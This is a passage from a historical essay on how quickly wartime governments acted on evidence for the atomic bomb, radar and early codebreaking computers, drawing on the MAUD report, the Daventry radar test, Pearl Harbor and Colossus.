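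The committee also admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because less than a critical mass does nothing and making a critical mass would itself take a great deal of time and money. Ministers therefore could not see a demonstration before deciding. The committee could only offer to spread the risk over time, since the largest spending could wait until engineers had tried a 20-stage model of the separation plant.

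Members of the committee became convinced at different times. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, decided in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "not only possible – it was inevitable", according to Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*. He then asked the mathematician G. I. Taylor to work out how powerful the blast would be, which would help determine whether the weapon mattered.

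### Briggs's safe and Bush's check

According to the Nuclear Museum, Oliphant sent the MAUD findings to the Uranium Committee in Washington in about March 1941 and heard nothing. These were presumably early findings, since the final report did not yet exist. In August he flew to the United States to find out what had happened. Briggs, whom he found "inarticulate and unimpressive", had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then took the case to Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley. In September Lawrence discussed uranium in Chicago with the physicist Arthur Compton and with James Conant, Bush's deputy, and they agreed that the programme needed a push. British officials told Oliphant that he had been out of order in speaking so frankly to the Americans.

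The dates suggest that Oliphant did less to free the American programme than Ord credits him with. According to Atomic Archive, Bush and Conant had a draft of the MAUD report within days of 11 July, through their own office in London. By locking the British work in his safe, Briggs kept it from the committee's scientists, who might have checked it months earlier, but Bush, who would brief the president, already had the draft when Oliphant landed. Oliphant's visit probably saved weeks. It made Lawrence and Compton into advocates, and Smyth lists the urging of physicists among Bush's reasons for acting. Briggs also deserves some credit. He had asked for an outside review that spring, and on 18 July, after hearing that review and his presentation, Bush's organisation approved $267,000 for uranium.

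The reviewers, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences under Compton, had already reported in May and again on 11 July, but neither report gave Bush what he wanted. The British MAUD report gave a weight, a cost, a date and a method, and it came from scientists whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt all respected. The Nuclear Museum describes it as the proof that Bush and Conant had been waiting for. On 28 June Roosevelt had also put Bush in charge of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development, where, according to the Nuclear Museum, he reported directly to the president. The MAUD report and Bush's direct access to Roosevelt came within three weeks of each other, so it is hard to know how much either alone would have sped things up.

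Bush had the Academy committee look again instead of simply passing on the British conclusion, and gave it specific questions about critical mass and destructive power. Its third report (National Academy of Sciences, 1941) is dated 6 November.

| | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in one bomb | 25 pounds (11 kg) | Between 2 and 100 kg |
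| Destructive effect | 1,800 tons of TNT per bomb | About 30 tons of TNT per kg |
| Separation plant | £5 million (about $20 million) | $50–100 million |
| First bombs | End of 1943 | Three or four years |

The Americans were more cautious than the British on almost every point. They estimated that an 11-kilogram bomb would do the damage of about 340 tons of TNT, less than a fifth of the British figure, mainly because they thought so fast an explosion would waste much of its energy as heat. They knew that Taylor disagreed but had not seen his calculation. They still concluded that the bombs should be "of decisive importance", so the fivefold difference in the blast estimates did not change the advice.

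Smyth counted the British and American reports as independent evaluations because nobody had shown the Academy committee the MAUD report. The reports were mostly independent. The Americans calculated critical mass themselves, but to estimate the share of the uranium that would react before the bomb blew itself apart, they relied on a secret British manuscript by the physicist Maurice Pryce, which they checked against rougher estimates by Fermi and Compton. An official who treated the two reports as wholly separate would have overcounted the evidence a little.

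### From 9 October 1941 to the decision to build

Bush saw Roosevelt on 9 October without waiting for the Academy, only six days after receiving the official copy of the MAUD report through Conant. According to Smyth, he summarised the British views, which were optimistic on the whole, and pointed out how uncertain the predictions were. Besides telling Bush to hurry, Roosevelt agreed to pay for the work from a special source and to exchange information fully with the British. He also limited discussion of policy to himself, Vice President Henry Wallace, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and Conant.

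Two days later Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that their countries coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly, according to Attlee and Churchill (1945), in *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill*. He would hardly have kept the project from most of his cabinet and offered to share it with an ally if he had thought it was just another laboratory project. This is the best evidence that he now believed the bomb was real, or close to it, and decisive, but it is indirect. According to the nuclear-history blog Restricted Data, the record of his views on the bomb between 1939 and 1941 has big gaps.

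Bush sent the Academy's report to Roosevelt on 27 November and told him it was more conservative than the British one. Ten days later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. When the uranium scientists met on 18 December, Conant told them that the new policy was an all-out effort and that only the military value of a bomb justified it. Smyth remembered the enthusiasm and urgency of the meeting.

Roosevelt's written reply to the Academy's report is a short note telling Bush "I think you had best keep this in your own safe". The Department of Energy treats it as the tentative go-ahead to build the bomb, and it is usually dated 19 January 1942. But Cameron Reed, a physicist who has studied the originals, thinks the handwritten month could be "Jun" instead of "Jan". On the government's microfilm, the note comes right after a letter of 17 June 1942 in which Bush sent the president a plan for $85 million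 worth of plants. However, Roosevelt had already written "OK" on that letter, so he had no obvious need to send a note too. Reed leaves the question open, so any estimate of the government's delay that uses 19 January as its end date is also uncertain.

The first written approval with a secure date is therefore *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (Roosevelt, 1942), of 11 March. The president wanted the work pushed with regard to time, which he called "very much of the essence", and he was willing to hand it to the War Department if Bush was sure of its secrecy. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, presents this memo as the authorisation of the Manhattan Project. A historian who dates approval by the funding of factories can instead choose the "OK" of June 1942, 1,050 days after Einstein's letter. All these dates mark steps in authorising something that Roosevelt seems to have believed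 in since October.

### Were the Americans slow?

The usual verdict is that they were. Ord writes that a badly run and poorly funded committee held up the American programme for three years. Two is closer, since Bush had largely replaced the committee by December 1941, but the complaint deserves a test. The 799 days from Einstein's letter to the October meeting divide at the two British documents. (The Frisch–Peierls memorandum is dated only to March 1940, so the count uses the end of the month.)

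| Interval | Days | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 1939 to end of March 1940 | 242 | Nobody had shown that a deliverable bomb was possible |
| End of March 1940 to 15 July 1941 | 471 | The British had a calculation and were checking it |
| 15 July to 9 October 1941 | 86 | The British conclusion was in Washington |

For the first 242 days, American officials, like everyone else, did not know what to build. Even if Roosevelt had believed every word of Einstein's letter, he could have ordered more research but not a bomb, because no physicist could have told him how to make one.

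The 471 days are harder to judge. Much of that time went on useful scepticism, as the British tested whether Frisch and Peierls were right. The Americans were not checking that claim and, as the MAUD Committee remarked, were mostly working on reactors. Money does not explain why the British did better, although the two waits for funds, 111 days and 146, do look bad. British universities paid for the MAUD research themselves until September 1940, and the first government contracts came to about £7,500 among four of them, or some $30,000. Columbia's first contract alone was larger. The British did better because they asked a better question and put the people who could answer it on the committee.

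A better American committee might have saved perhaps a few months. The British took fifteen months to answer the right question. If the Americans had asked it in the same spring, they might have finished somewhat sooner because they had more physicists to spare, but saving a year seems unlikely. They had a second chance in the autumn of 1940, when, according to Atomic Archive, they were first in touch with the MAUD Committee. Briggs's habit of locking papers away matters most to that second chance.

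Some of the last 86 days went on getting the report through official channels and some on Bush's check. That is not long for a claim that led to a programme that would eventually take over a good part of American industry. The record does not show Roosevelt hesitating for long at any point. He backed research the morning after Sachs first saw him in 1939, and an urgent programme at the meeting where Bush first gave him the British case. The delay came from the committee between the physicists and the president, and from the state of physics.

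Officials moved quickly at the end partly because the cost estimates that persuaded them were much too low. MAUD estimated that a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium by pumping it as a gas through fine barriers, would cost about $20 million. By Ord's figures, the Americans spent about 27 percent of $1.8 billion on that method, or nearly $490 million. The comparison is rough because the plants differed in size, but the gap is large. If Bush had given Roosevelt the true cost in October 1941, the action threshold for building would have been much higher, and the president might well have asked for more proof.

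### The same findings in London and Moscow

Britain and the Soviet Union also had the MAUD findings, Britain because its scientists wrote them and the Soviet Union because its spies obtained them. Germany had its own physicists but no such report. The four governments make a fairly good historical comparison.

| Government | Evidence in hand | What leaders then did | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | MAUD report, 15 July 1941 | Churchill backed a bomb project, 30 August 1941 | 46 days |
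| United States | MAUD draft, mid-July 1941 | Roosevelt ordered urgent work, 9 October 1941 | 86 days |
| Soviet Union | Espionage on MAUD, September 1941 | Small programme, September 1942; top priority, August 1945 | About 1 year; nearly 4 years |
| Germany | Briefings by its own physicists, 1942 | Continued research without a full bomb programme | No end date |

The British lag is seventeen months, rather than 46 days, if counted from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Officials spent almost all of that time waiting for the MAUD Committee to advise them whether to believe the memorandum.

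The claim reached Churchill through Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, his scientific adviser and close friend. Churchill liked his science in ten lines, and Ruane (2022) describes how Lindemann condensed the MAUD report for him on 27 August, driven by fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Lindemann argued that whoever possessed the bomb "would be able to dictate terms to the world". Three days later Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for their opinion in a minute that began "Although personally I am quite content with the existing explosives". They recommended immediate action with maximum priority.

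Churchill's minute reads more like trust in Lindemann than a sudden realisation that a weapon would decide the war. In 1945 he wrote that without Lindemann's briefings he would not have turned the power of the state to what was then "a remote and speculative project". By the time he wrote the minute, though, he didn't need anyone to raise the possibility of such a weapon. In a 1924 article prepared with Lindemann's help, he had wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a township.

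Relying on one sponsor caused problems within weeks. When Roosevelt proposed a joint project in October, Lindemann wanted the bomb to be British, and Churchill turned the offer down. Ruane writes that most other government scientists thought Lindemann too optimistic about what Britain could do alone. A year later Lindemann had changed his mind, but the Americans no longer wanted an equal partner. Attlee and Churchill's 1945 statement omits this and describes the two countries as joining their efforts as soon as Roosevelt wrote. Ruane's account, which rests on Lindemann's minutes, is more believable.

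### Germany: early interest and no full programme

Germany's government was the first to take fission seriously. Its officials held a secret meeting on 29 April 1939, and a project in the war office followed immediately, more than five months before Sachs saw Roosevelt. Ord counts this as a moderate political commitment, a year ahead of Britain's.

The decisive briefings came in 1942. In June, Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, and his colleagues briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in Berlin. Speer wrote in his 1969 memoirs that the physicists asked for so little money that it surprised him, and later told him to expect nothing for three or four years. He gave up on a bomb that autumn and let them continue with a reactor. The details need caution because Speer was writing long afterwards and had every reason to present himself as a sensible manager, but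 Germany certainly never built the plants needed to make a bomb.

The National Academy of Sciences had also told Roosevelt "three or four years" the previous November, and he went ahead. One likely reason he and Speer chose differently is that they were planning for different wars. Speer needed weapons for a war he expected to end before a bomb could be ready, so he could believe a bomb was possible without thinking it would be decisive. The Americans had just entered the war, feared a German bomb, and had an economy large enough to build the plants without giving up much else, so a bomb that would take three or four years still seemed worth building.

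The physicists' own doubts must have mattered too. According to Ord, the evidence suggests that the German programme never considered a fast-neutron bomb of the kind Frisch and Peierls had described. The MAUD Committee had asked for the highest priority, while the German physicists asked for a modest budget. A minister in Speer's place could infer from that request what they expected to achieve, and he would have needed a strong reason of his own to believe in the bomb more than the people who knew most about uranium.

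### The Soviet Union: good evidence and little action until Hiroshima

Soviet scientists had reached the right physics on their own. Ord names theirs as the only other team that certainly worked out the need for fast neutrons. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, wrote to the defence commissar, Marshal Timoshenko, to urge military work on uranium. He argued from recent research that a chain reaction was possible in uranium-235 (Maslov 1941). He had also sent proposals to the commissariat's inventions bureau, the kind of office that received plans for unsinkable ships.

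According to the archivists who published Maslov's letter, it was a last attempt, made after leading Moscow scientists had strongly criticised the idea. The defence officials asked an expert to assess it. Khlopin (1941), in *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, replied on 17 April that he was sceptical because of the difficulty of separating uranium isotopes in the quantities needed for practical work. He was right that separation was the hard part, and it later accounted for about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. British scientists estimated the cost of separation that same spring.

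Two months later Germany invaded, and the Soviet government gave its uranium work a lower priority. In September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), Stalin learned of the MAUD project through espionage. He did very little about it for about a year. German troops were approaching Moscow that autumn, which is enough to explain the first months of delay. A stolen report may also be harder to act on than a colleague's, since nobody can question the people who wrote it.

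In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving as a lieutenant, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from them, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. He was right about the cause. American physicists had set up a voluntary system in the spring of 1940 for withholding papers on fission, and Smyth praised its success. The missing papers were strong evidence to a reader who knew which ones to expect. Flerov sent pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb to Igor Kurchatov, who would later lead the Soviet project, and got no response. He then wrote to Stalin.

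On 28 September 1942 the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Roosevelt had chosen the same middle option a year earlier, asking for an investigation and a report. How much Flerov influenced the order is uncertain, because the spies were reporting as well. The resulting programme was small, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 by Ord's count. Kurchatov later pleaded for more support in a letter to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, and described the "colossal development" of the work abroad. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has published the letter in translation.

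The atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August Stalin's government, which had been receiving intelligence about the bomb for nearly four years, created a special committee under Beria with sweeping powers to build one, and the work had top priority from then on. Part of the reason for the delay must be that Stalin needed a demonstration before he would believe in the bomb, but two other things had also changed by then. The war in Europe had ended in May, which freed men and materials that he could not spare in 1942, and his main rival now had the bomb and had used it. Disbelief alone therefore can't explain the four-year lag. The intelligence had probably persuaded him by 1943 that a bomb might be real, but he may not have thought it would matter to the war he was fighting. If so, he was right, since Germany surrendered before anyone had a bomb.

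## Radar: a demonstration to officials who already wanted an answer

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and detecting the small part that the objects reflect. The scientists who proposed it in Britain tested the idea with an existing bomber and radio station, whereas the MAUD Committee, six years later, could not show ministers a small atomic explosion before asking them for a factory. The Air Ministry received the radar proposal on 12 February 1935, one of its officials watched the test on 26 February, and by 4 March its director of scientific research was describing a network of stations along the coast. The ministry moved this quickly partly because the evidence was good and partly because it had spent years looking for a way to detect bombers and had run out of ideas.

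### The bomber problem

In 1918 British fighters could take off as raiders crossed the coast and still hope to catch them. Bombers later doubled in speed. No place in England was more than twenty minutes' flight from the sea, and a fighter might need ten of those minutes to climb, according to the official history of the Royal Air Force (RAF) in ibiblio's *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*. Unless somebody could spot the bombers well out to sea, fighters would have to patrol constantly, which would soon wear out the squadrons.

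The ministry's best hope was the acoustic mirror, a huge concrete structure that collected the sound of engines, but trials at Hythe in Kent were disappointing. Researchers also considered detecting the engines' heat or the electrical effects of their ignition, but every method had serious defects, according to the official history of home defence in ibiblio's *Disarmament and Rearmament*. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, said in 1932 that the bomber would always get through, and the ministry could not show that he was wrong. When the RAF held mock raids on London in 1934, most of the bombers reached their targets unopposed. Soon afterwards, according to Purbeck Radar, a ministry scientist, A. P. Rowe, arranged to show the mirrors on Romney Marsh to Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran research and development. Before Dowding arrived, Rowe found that the noise of a horse-drawn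 milk float made the mirrors useless.

Late in 1934 H. E. Wimperis, the director of scientific research, proposed a small committee that would include outside scientists. Henry Tizard, who would later pass on the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, chaired it. The other members were Wimperis, the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett, with Rowe as secretary. They were to consider how far "recent advances in scientific and technical knowledge" could strengthen air defence, as quoted in Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. The Tizard Committee was therefore looking for ways to improve air defence before it had any invention to judge. It was also close to people who could act. Wimperis worked under Dowding, whose backing he needed for any request to the Treasury, and the committee's report would go to the Committee of Imperial Defence, according to the Evening Star's *Danger from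 the Air* (1935).

### From death ray to detection

Wimperis was at first interested in a death ray. He asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the radio department of the National Physical Laboratory, whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. The radar engineer Robert Hanbury Brown, who joined Watson-Watt's team in 1936, sets out the calculation in Radar Pages, which shows that they could not. Warming a man by 2°C in ten minutes at 600 metres would take about 30 megawatts, even with a strongly focused beam. This was far more than any transmitter of the time could produce, and a metal aircraft would shield its crew anyway. Watson-Watt ended his reply by offering figures on the "still difficult, but less unpromising" problem of detecting aircraft by radio. The Tizard Committee held its first meeting on 28 January 1935 and took up the offer.

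*Precursors to Radar* (Austin 1999) reconstructs the calculation, which Watson-Watt's assistant Arnold Wilkins did. A bomber with a wingspan of 25 metres acts as an aerial tuned to a wavelength of 50 metres. If it flies 6 kilometres up and 6 kilometres away, each ampere in the transmitting aerial drives about 1.5 milliamperes through the wings, which radiate in turn and produce a field of about 15 microvolts per metre back on the ground. Short-wave broadcasting stations commonly used 15 amperes. After allowing generously for losses, Watson-Watt put the echo at about 100 microvolts per metre, which ordinary receivers could pick up. He admitted he was nervous that the answer might be wrong by a factor of ten, but thought that "even that would not be fatal".

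His memorandum of 12 February also explained how to locate an aircraft from its radio echo. His department already measured the height of the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, by timing the return of short radio pulses. Timing the echo from an aircraft would give its distance, and distances from three places would fix its position. Tizard and Wimperis wanted to ask the Treasury for £10,000 at once. Dowding was interested but insisted on seeing a simple practical demonstration before he committed scarce funds, according to Purbeck Radar.

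His question was narrow because engineers already knew how to transmit, time and display pulses. The new claim was that an aeroplane would reflect enough radio energy to detect, and a test could settle that without building a radar set.

### The Daventry test

The BBC's short-wave station at Daventry broadcast on 49.8 metres, almost exactly the wavelength Wilkins had assumed. On 26 February 1935 a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through its beam. In a field near Weedon, about six miles from the transmitter, Wilkins had set up two aerials, one behind the other, and a receiver borrowed from the ionosphere work. The equipment adjusted the two signals so that the station's direct wave cancelled out, leaving a flat line on a cathode-ray tube. Waves reflected from the aircraft arrived at a different angle, which changed the delay between the aerials, so they didn't cancel and the line moved.

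The bomber strayed off course and one of the four runs was disappointing, but the other three produced clear echoes at up to eight miles.

For a doubter this was strong evidence, because if aircraft reflected too little to detect, the line should not have moved each time the bomber passed. Stray interference might have moved it once, but was unlikely to do so three times in step with the aircraft. Cheating would also have been hard, since the transmitter belonged to the BBC and the aircraft to the RAF, whose pilot thought he was helping with "some B.B.C. job", according to ibiblio's account. The poor run should have lowered an official's confidence only slightly, because a bomber flying off course would have caused one even if detection worked.

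Dowding probably did not see the demonstration himself. The home defence history mentions his "visit to Weedon", but Hanbury Brown writes that only Watson-Watt, Wilkins and Rowe watched. Neither writer was there, but Hanbury Brown's list is more specific, and Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* also names Rowe as the observer. If that is right, Dowding accepted a report from his own department because an official he trusted had watched the screen.

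Accounts also differ on whether Dowding made the £10,000 available before the flight. In Austin's account he did, but in both official histories he insisted on the test first, which seems likelier. After the test he got permission to spend more than Wimperis had proposed. By 13 May four scientists were at work at Orford Ness on the Suffolk coast, according to Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration*. Watson-Watt's *British Radar in WW2* shows that on 24 July their equipment recorded three RAF biplanes that happened to be flying nearby and had no part in the planned trial, so nobody could have arranged for them to help.

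In September 1935 the Air Council, which ran the RAF, recommended a chain of stations from Southampton to the Tyne. The Treasury agreed to five stations as a first step and approved the main chain of twenty in August 1937. The chain began operating on Good Friday 1939. When war broke out that September, Britain had twenty stations at home and three overseas, and they could detect aircraft at medium heights a hundred miles from the coast.

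### Belief in the echo and belief in its value

By 4 March 1935, 20 days after the memorandum, Wimperis, the ministry's head of research, believed radar was real. He told Dowding that they had "in embryo, a new and potent means of detecting the approach of hostile aircraft". It is less clear how much his superiors thought it would change a war. The Air Staff held that Britain's real protection was to attack the enemy's air force over enemy territory, and until the last year of peace the RAF formed at least two new bomber squadrons for every new fighter squadron. An officer could accept everything that Rowe saw at Weedon and still think this right, because an echo had military value only if a report of it reached a fighter in time and someone on the ground could then steer that fighter to a bomber that might change course.

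Tizard, who had been a pilot in the First World War, saw that the RAF would have to learn this. On 13 July 1936 he asked the Air Staff for trials to find out how long fighters would take to intercept a bomber if they knew its rough position ten minutes before it reached the coast. The trials began at Biggin Hill airfield in Kent on 5 August (both dates are from Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'*). Some senior officers strongly resisted them, according to Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system*.

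At first the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers could turn freely, controllers had to keep working out new courses, and some interceptions failed. Once the crews improved, the organisers let the bombers vary their height and speed as well. By April 1937, in 17 of 20 experiments, controllers had guided the fighters to within three miles of a bomber that was changing height, speed and course.

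None of these trials used radar, because no station was ready to support them. The Air Staff was testing whether fighters could use early warning, and pilots were learning how, while engineers were still building the equipment to provide it. Campbell is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, who organised the trials, and she writes partly to correct the credit usually given to Dowding. Her account of the friction between the two men therefore needs some caution, but her dates and success rates don't depend on who deserves the credit.

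The radar stations made a poor start. In September 1936 the RAF planned an exercise in which five stations would report approaching bombers to Fighter Command, its new headquarters for air defence. Only Bawdsey Manor was ready, and nobody had tested it properly. Hanbury Brown, one of the operators, recalls in Radar Pages that they sat in silence with nothing to report while the air minister, Lord Swinton, looked over their shoulders.

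By the summer of 1937 only one station was in satisfactory working order. The Air Ministry nevertheless decided to build all twenty, because if it waited for the first five it could not finish the chain before the spring of 1940. In 1935 officials had refused to spend £10,000 without a test. Now, with better evidence but less time, they committed the country to the whole network before the first five stations worked.

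Later exercises dealt with problems that the test near Weedon had not raised. Several stations might detect the same raid and report it differently, so a group at Bawdsey developed a "filter room", where staff compared the reports and sent a single picture to the fighter controllers. The RAF moved the filter room to Fighter Command's headquarters, where it took control on 8 November 1938. Engineers also worked on telling British aircraft from hostile ones. With the whole system in place, fighters could stay on the ground until the enemy was on the way. According to the official RAF history, this was equivalent to multiplying the fighter force many times over.

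### Inventors without a customer

Radio echoes were used to detect ships as early as 1904, when the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer patented the telemobiloscope, a device for avoiding collisions in fog. It sent out radio waves from a spark transmitter and rang a bell when a ship reflected them. He demonstrated it in Cologne and to shipping companies in the Netherlands, but neither the shipping lines nor the German navy bought it. His audiences could hear the bell, so they had little reason to doubt the echo. But the device could not directly measure distance, and a captain who heard the bell would know only that some ship was out there, which he could already learn from its foghorn.

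The US Navy had a better case for radar than Britain did but took longer to act on it. The Navy traces its radar work to September 1922, when its radio engineers Albert Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young noticed that a steamer passing on the Potomac River distorted their reception. They suggested that destroyers spread out along a line could use the effect, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Early U.S. Navy Experimental Radars*. In November 1930 Young and a colleague detected an aircraft by accident. Their laboratory then started a project to detect enemy ships and aircraft, but the Navy gave it no extra money and the engineers worked on it part-time, according to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*.

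Disbelief explains only part of this delay. The early method, like Daventry's, used a continuous wave, and Patriots Point's *Naval Research Laboratory and RADAR* calls it unsuccessful. A warship needed a set that fit entirely on board and gave both distance and direction. That required pulses, which became practical with new cathode-ray tubes and more powerful transmitting tubes. Taylor began a pulse project in March 1934, and his engineer Robert Page tested a transmitter that December, about ten weeks before Daventry. The Americans were then technically ahead of the British.

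The laboratory had also been showing its work to the congressional subcommittee that controlled naval spending. According to ETHW's *Birth of Radio Location in the United States Navy*, one member heard the scientists out in 1935, promised nothing, and telephoned a few days later to say they would get another $100,000, an increase of 51 percent in the laboratory's annual funds. The laboratory then proposed fifteen fields of study in order of priority and ranked radio detection ninth. The Navy's Bureau of Engineering moved it up to third. For once the officials were keener than the inventors, though the inventors also had other projects to fund.

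In November 1935 a second engineer joined Page. The Navy first tried a radar on a ship, the destroyer *Leary*, in April 1937. The American lag, measured to November 1935, is about thirteen years if the steamer on the Potomac counts as adequate evidence, and less than a year if only the pulse test of December 1934 does.

### A correct reading at Opana

By 1941 the US Army had radar sets in Hawaii. On 7 December Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were operating the one at Opana, on the north of Oahu, which was due to close at seven in the morning. The truck to take them to breakfast had not come, so they kept the set running for practice. At 7:02 they picked up an echo 136 miles away. Lockard later told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that it was so large he at first suspected a fault (*Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*). He checked the equipment, decided that the echo was real, and reported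 an unusually large number of aircraft to the information centre at Fort Shafter. They were the first wave of the Japanese attack, 183 aircraft.

The staff who plotted such reports had just gone to breakfast. The only officer there was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot who had seen the plotting board in operation once before. He told Lockard, "Well, don't worry about it." In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, he said he had suspected that American B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. He agreed that he had very little idea of his duties and had thought the morning was a practice run. The call came at about 7:20, and he heard the attack begin a little over half an hour later.

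Tyler believed the radar's evidence that aircraft were approaching but was wrong about whose they were. Lockard's echo did not show the aircraft's nationality, and Tyler, who had been to the centre only once before, could not judge whether it was too big for a flight of B-17s. He did not tell anyone else who might have been able to judge, and even if he had, no fighters were ready. The British had worked on these same gaps in the years after 1936, through the filter room, the identification devices and the drill at Biggin Hill.

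By then the Army accepted that radar worked, but at least one senior commander was not convinced it would matter. The Army's command in Hawaii owned working sets and ran them for training. But according to a history by Thurston Clarke quoted in the Star-Advertiser, its commander, Lieutenant General Walter Short, did not understand radar and was unconvinced of its value.

### Separating the conditions from the threat of war

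The British government was quick to believe in radar. It faced a rearming Germany, and it had a recognised problem, a committee close to the people who controlled funding, and a cheap test that an official could watch. The table compares these conditions with those in the slower cases, including the Uranium Committee's stalled work on the bomb.

| Case | Recognised problem | Access to money | Cheap, clear test | Threat of war |
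|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1935 | Yes, the bomber | Yes, through Wimperis and Dowding | Yes | Growing |
| Hülsmeyer, 1904 | Fog, with an existing remedy | No | Yes | Little |
| US Navy, 1922 to 1934 | Not a pressing one | Little before 1934 | Yes, for detection | Little |
| Uranium Committee, 1939 to 1941 | A feared German bomb | Weak | No | Strong |

The threat of war was not enough on its own. Washington faced that threat in 1940, but the Uranium Committee moved slowly without a test or a good calculation. Recognising the problem was not enough either. An MP told the Commons in June 1935 that when the need is clearly explained "science is always able to provide something", according to Hansard's *Air Defence*. But the ministry had explained its need clearly for years and had received only concrete mirrors, and the Tizard Committee's own first idea could not physically work.

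Britain had another committee working on the same German threat, the higher-level Air Defence Research Committee, and in June 1938 Winston Churchill complained that it was slow. *Churchill's frustration with the Air Defence Research Committee* (Churchill, 1938) compares its work to a "slow-motion picture" and says that tests of new shells were so small and rare as to be futile. Churchill was not a neutral witness, because his friend Frederick Lindemann had been pressing for aerial mines, which the Air Staff disliked. According to Campbell, Douglas thought Lindemann had never really believed in radar, so Lindemann may have misjudged the more useful invention of 1935, though he sponsored the bomb very effectively in 1941. But if Churchill was even partly right, the German threat and a committee were not enough to guarantee fast work, and the cheap and decisive test at Daventry explains more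 of radar's speed.

Other evidence favours the threat of war, or at least the timing, as the explanation. Eight countries developed radar independently between 1934 and 1939, most of them without an equivalent of the Tizard Committee. All eight had the same new tubes, and several feared the same war. The British government created the committee because it feared bombers, so we can't tell from the British record whether a similar committee would have moved as quickly in a calmer decade. The United States is the closest case to a peacetime test. It expected no war in 1935, yet the laboratory got its money within days of putting its case to a congressman who could supply it. That suggests access has some effect without a threat, although the money was for the whole laboratory, and radar was ninth on its list.

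## Early computing: machines whose importance officials could not yet see

Like radar, early electronic computers reached governments as answers to problems that officials already had, and the officials who paid for them mostly made up their minds within months. But each official was buying a machine for one task, such as finding the settings of a German cipher or calculating where shells would land. Governments saw that the machines worked long before they saw that computers were a general-purpose technology, useful for many different activities.

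### A request for typists

The quickest official decision in early computing was about staff. By October 1941 Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park were using electromechanical machines called bombes to find the settings of Enigma, a cipher that protected much of Germany's military radio traffic. On 21 October Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry bypassed their managers and wrote to Churchill. Their letter, reprinted in *Letter to Winston Churchill* (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 2004), described months of failed requests through the normal channels. They were finding the German naval keys at least twelve hours late every day because they were short of about twenty clerks, and they could not decode everything they intercepted from the Middle East without about twenty more typists.

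Milner-Barry took the letter to Downing Street and gave it to a puzzled aide. In a handwritten note dated the next day, Churchill told General Ismay, his chief military assistant, "Make sure they have all they want on extreme priority", according to The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park*. Ismay replied 27 days later that the staff were arriving quickly, though not all had come.

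Churchill could answer in a day because he already knew that the bombes worked and how useful their results were. He had visited Bletchley on 6 September, and he read translated decrypts from locked boxes that only he could unlock, according to the International Churchill Society. The four men had to persuade him only that they were short of staff, which they were well placed to know. If they had exaggerated, the country would have lost only the work of a few dozen clerks and typists.

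Other parts of the government did not yet share this belief. The letter's signatories thought nobody was impressing on the outside authorities who allocated labour how important the work was. Secrecy was probably one reason. Even Churchill's principal private secretary, who rode with him to Bletchley that September, had no idea what went on inside. A leader can therefore believe a capability is decisive while the officials whose help it needs still treat it as a minor claim on their resources.

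### Colossus: proposal and doubts

Churchill's belief in the decrypts also helped secure funding for Colossus, the electronic machine that Bletchley used against a different cipher, which the British called Tunny. The German high command used this cipher for its most important teleprinter messages, encrypting them on a machine with twelve wheels. To read a message, the codebreakers had to find each wheel's starting position. In November 1942 the mathematician William Tutte found a way to do this by counting. The first two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, which gave 1,271 possible starting pairs. At the right pair, the wheels' output agreed with a suitably processed version of the message slightly more often than expected by chance. Testing every pair against a message of several thousand characters took millions of comparisons, too many to do routinely by hand.

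Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, took charge of building machines to do the counting. The first, the Heath Robinson, compared two loops of paper tape, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns. On 20 February 1943, before anyone had a working machine, Ismay wrote to the Post Office's chief engineer on behalf of the Chiefs of Staff and authorised "every facility in the way of staff and materials" for the attack on Tunny.

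Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station at Dollis Hill in London, doubted that anyone could keep two tapes in step at such speeds. He proposed replacing the second tape with valves (vacuum tubes), which would generate the wheel patterns electronically. The first Colossus eventually had about 1,600 of them. Copeland (2004) explains in *Colossus Origins and Originators* that this alarmed people because engineers knew valves mainly from radio sets, which their owners switched on and off, and valves often failed in those conditions. The doubters were right about radio sets, but Flowers had used 3,000 to 4,000 valves in an experimental telephone installation before the war and found that they lasted for very long periods if left on.

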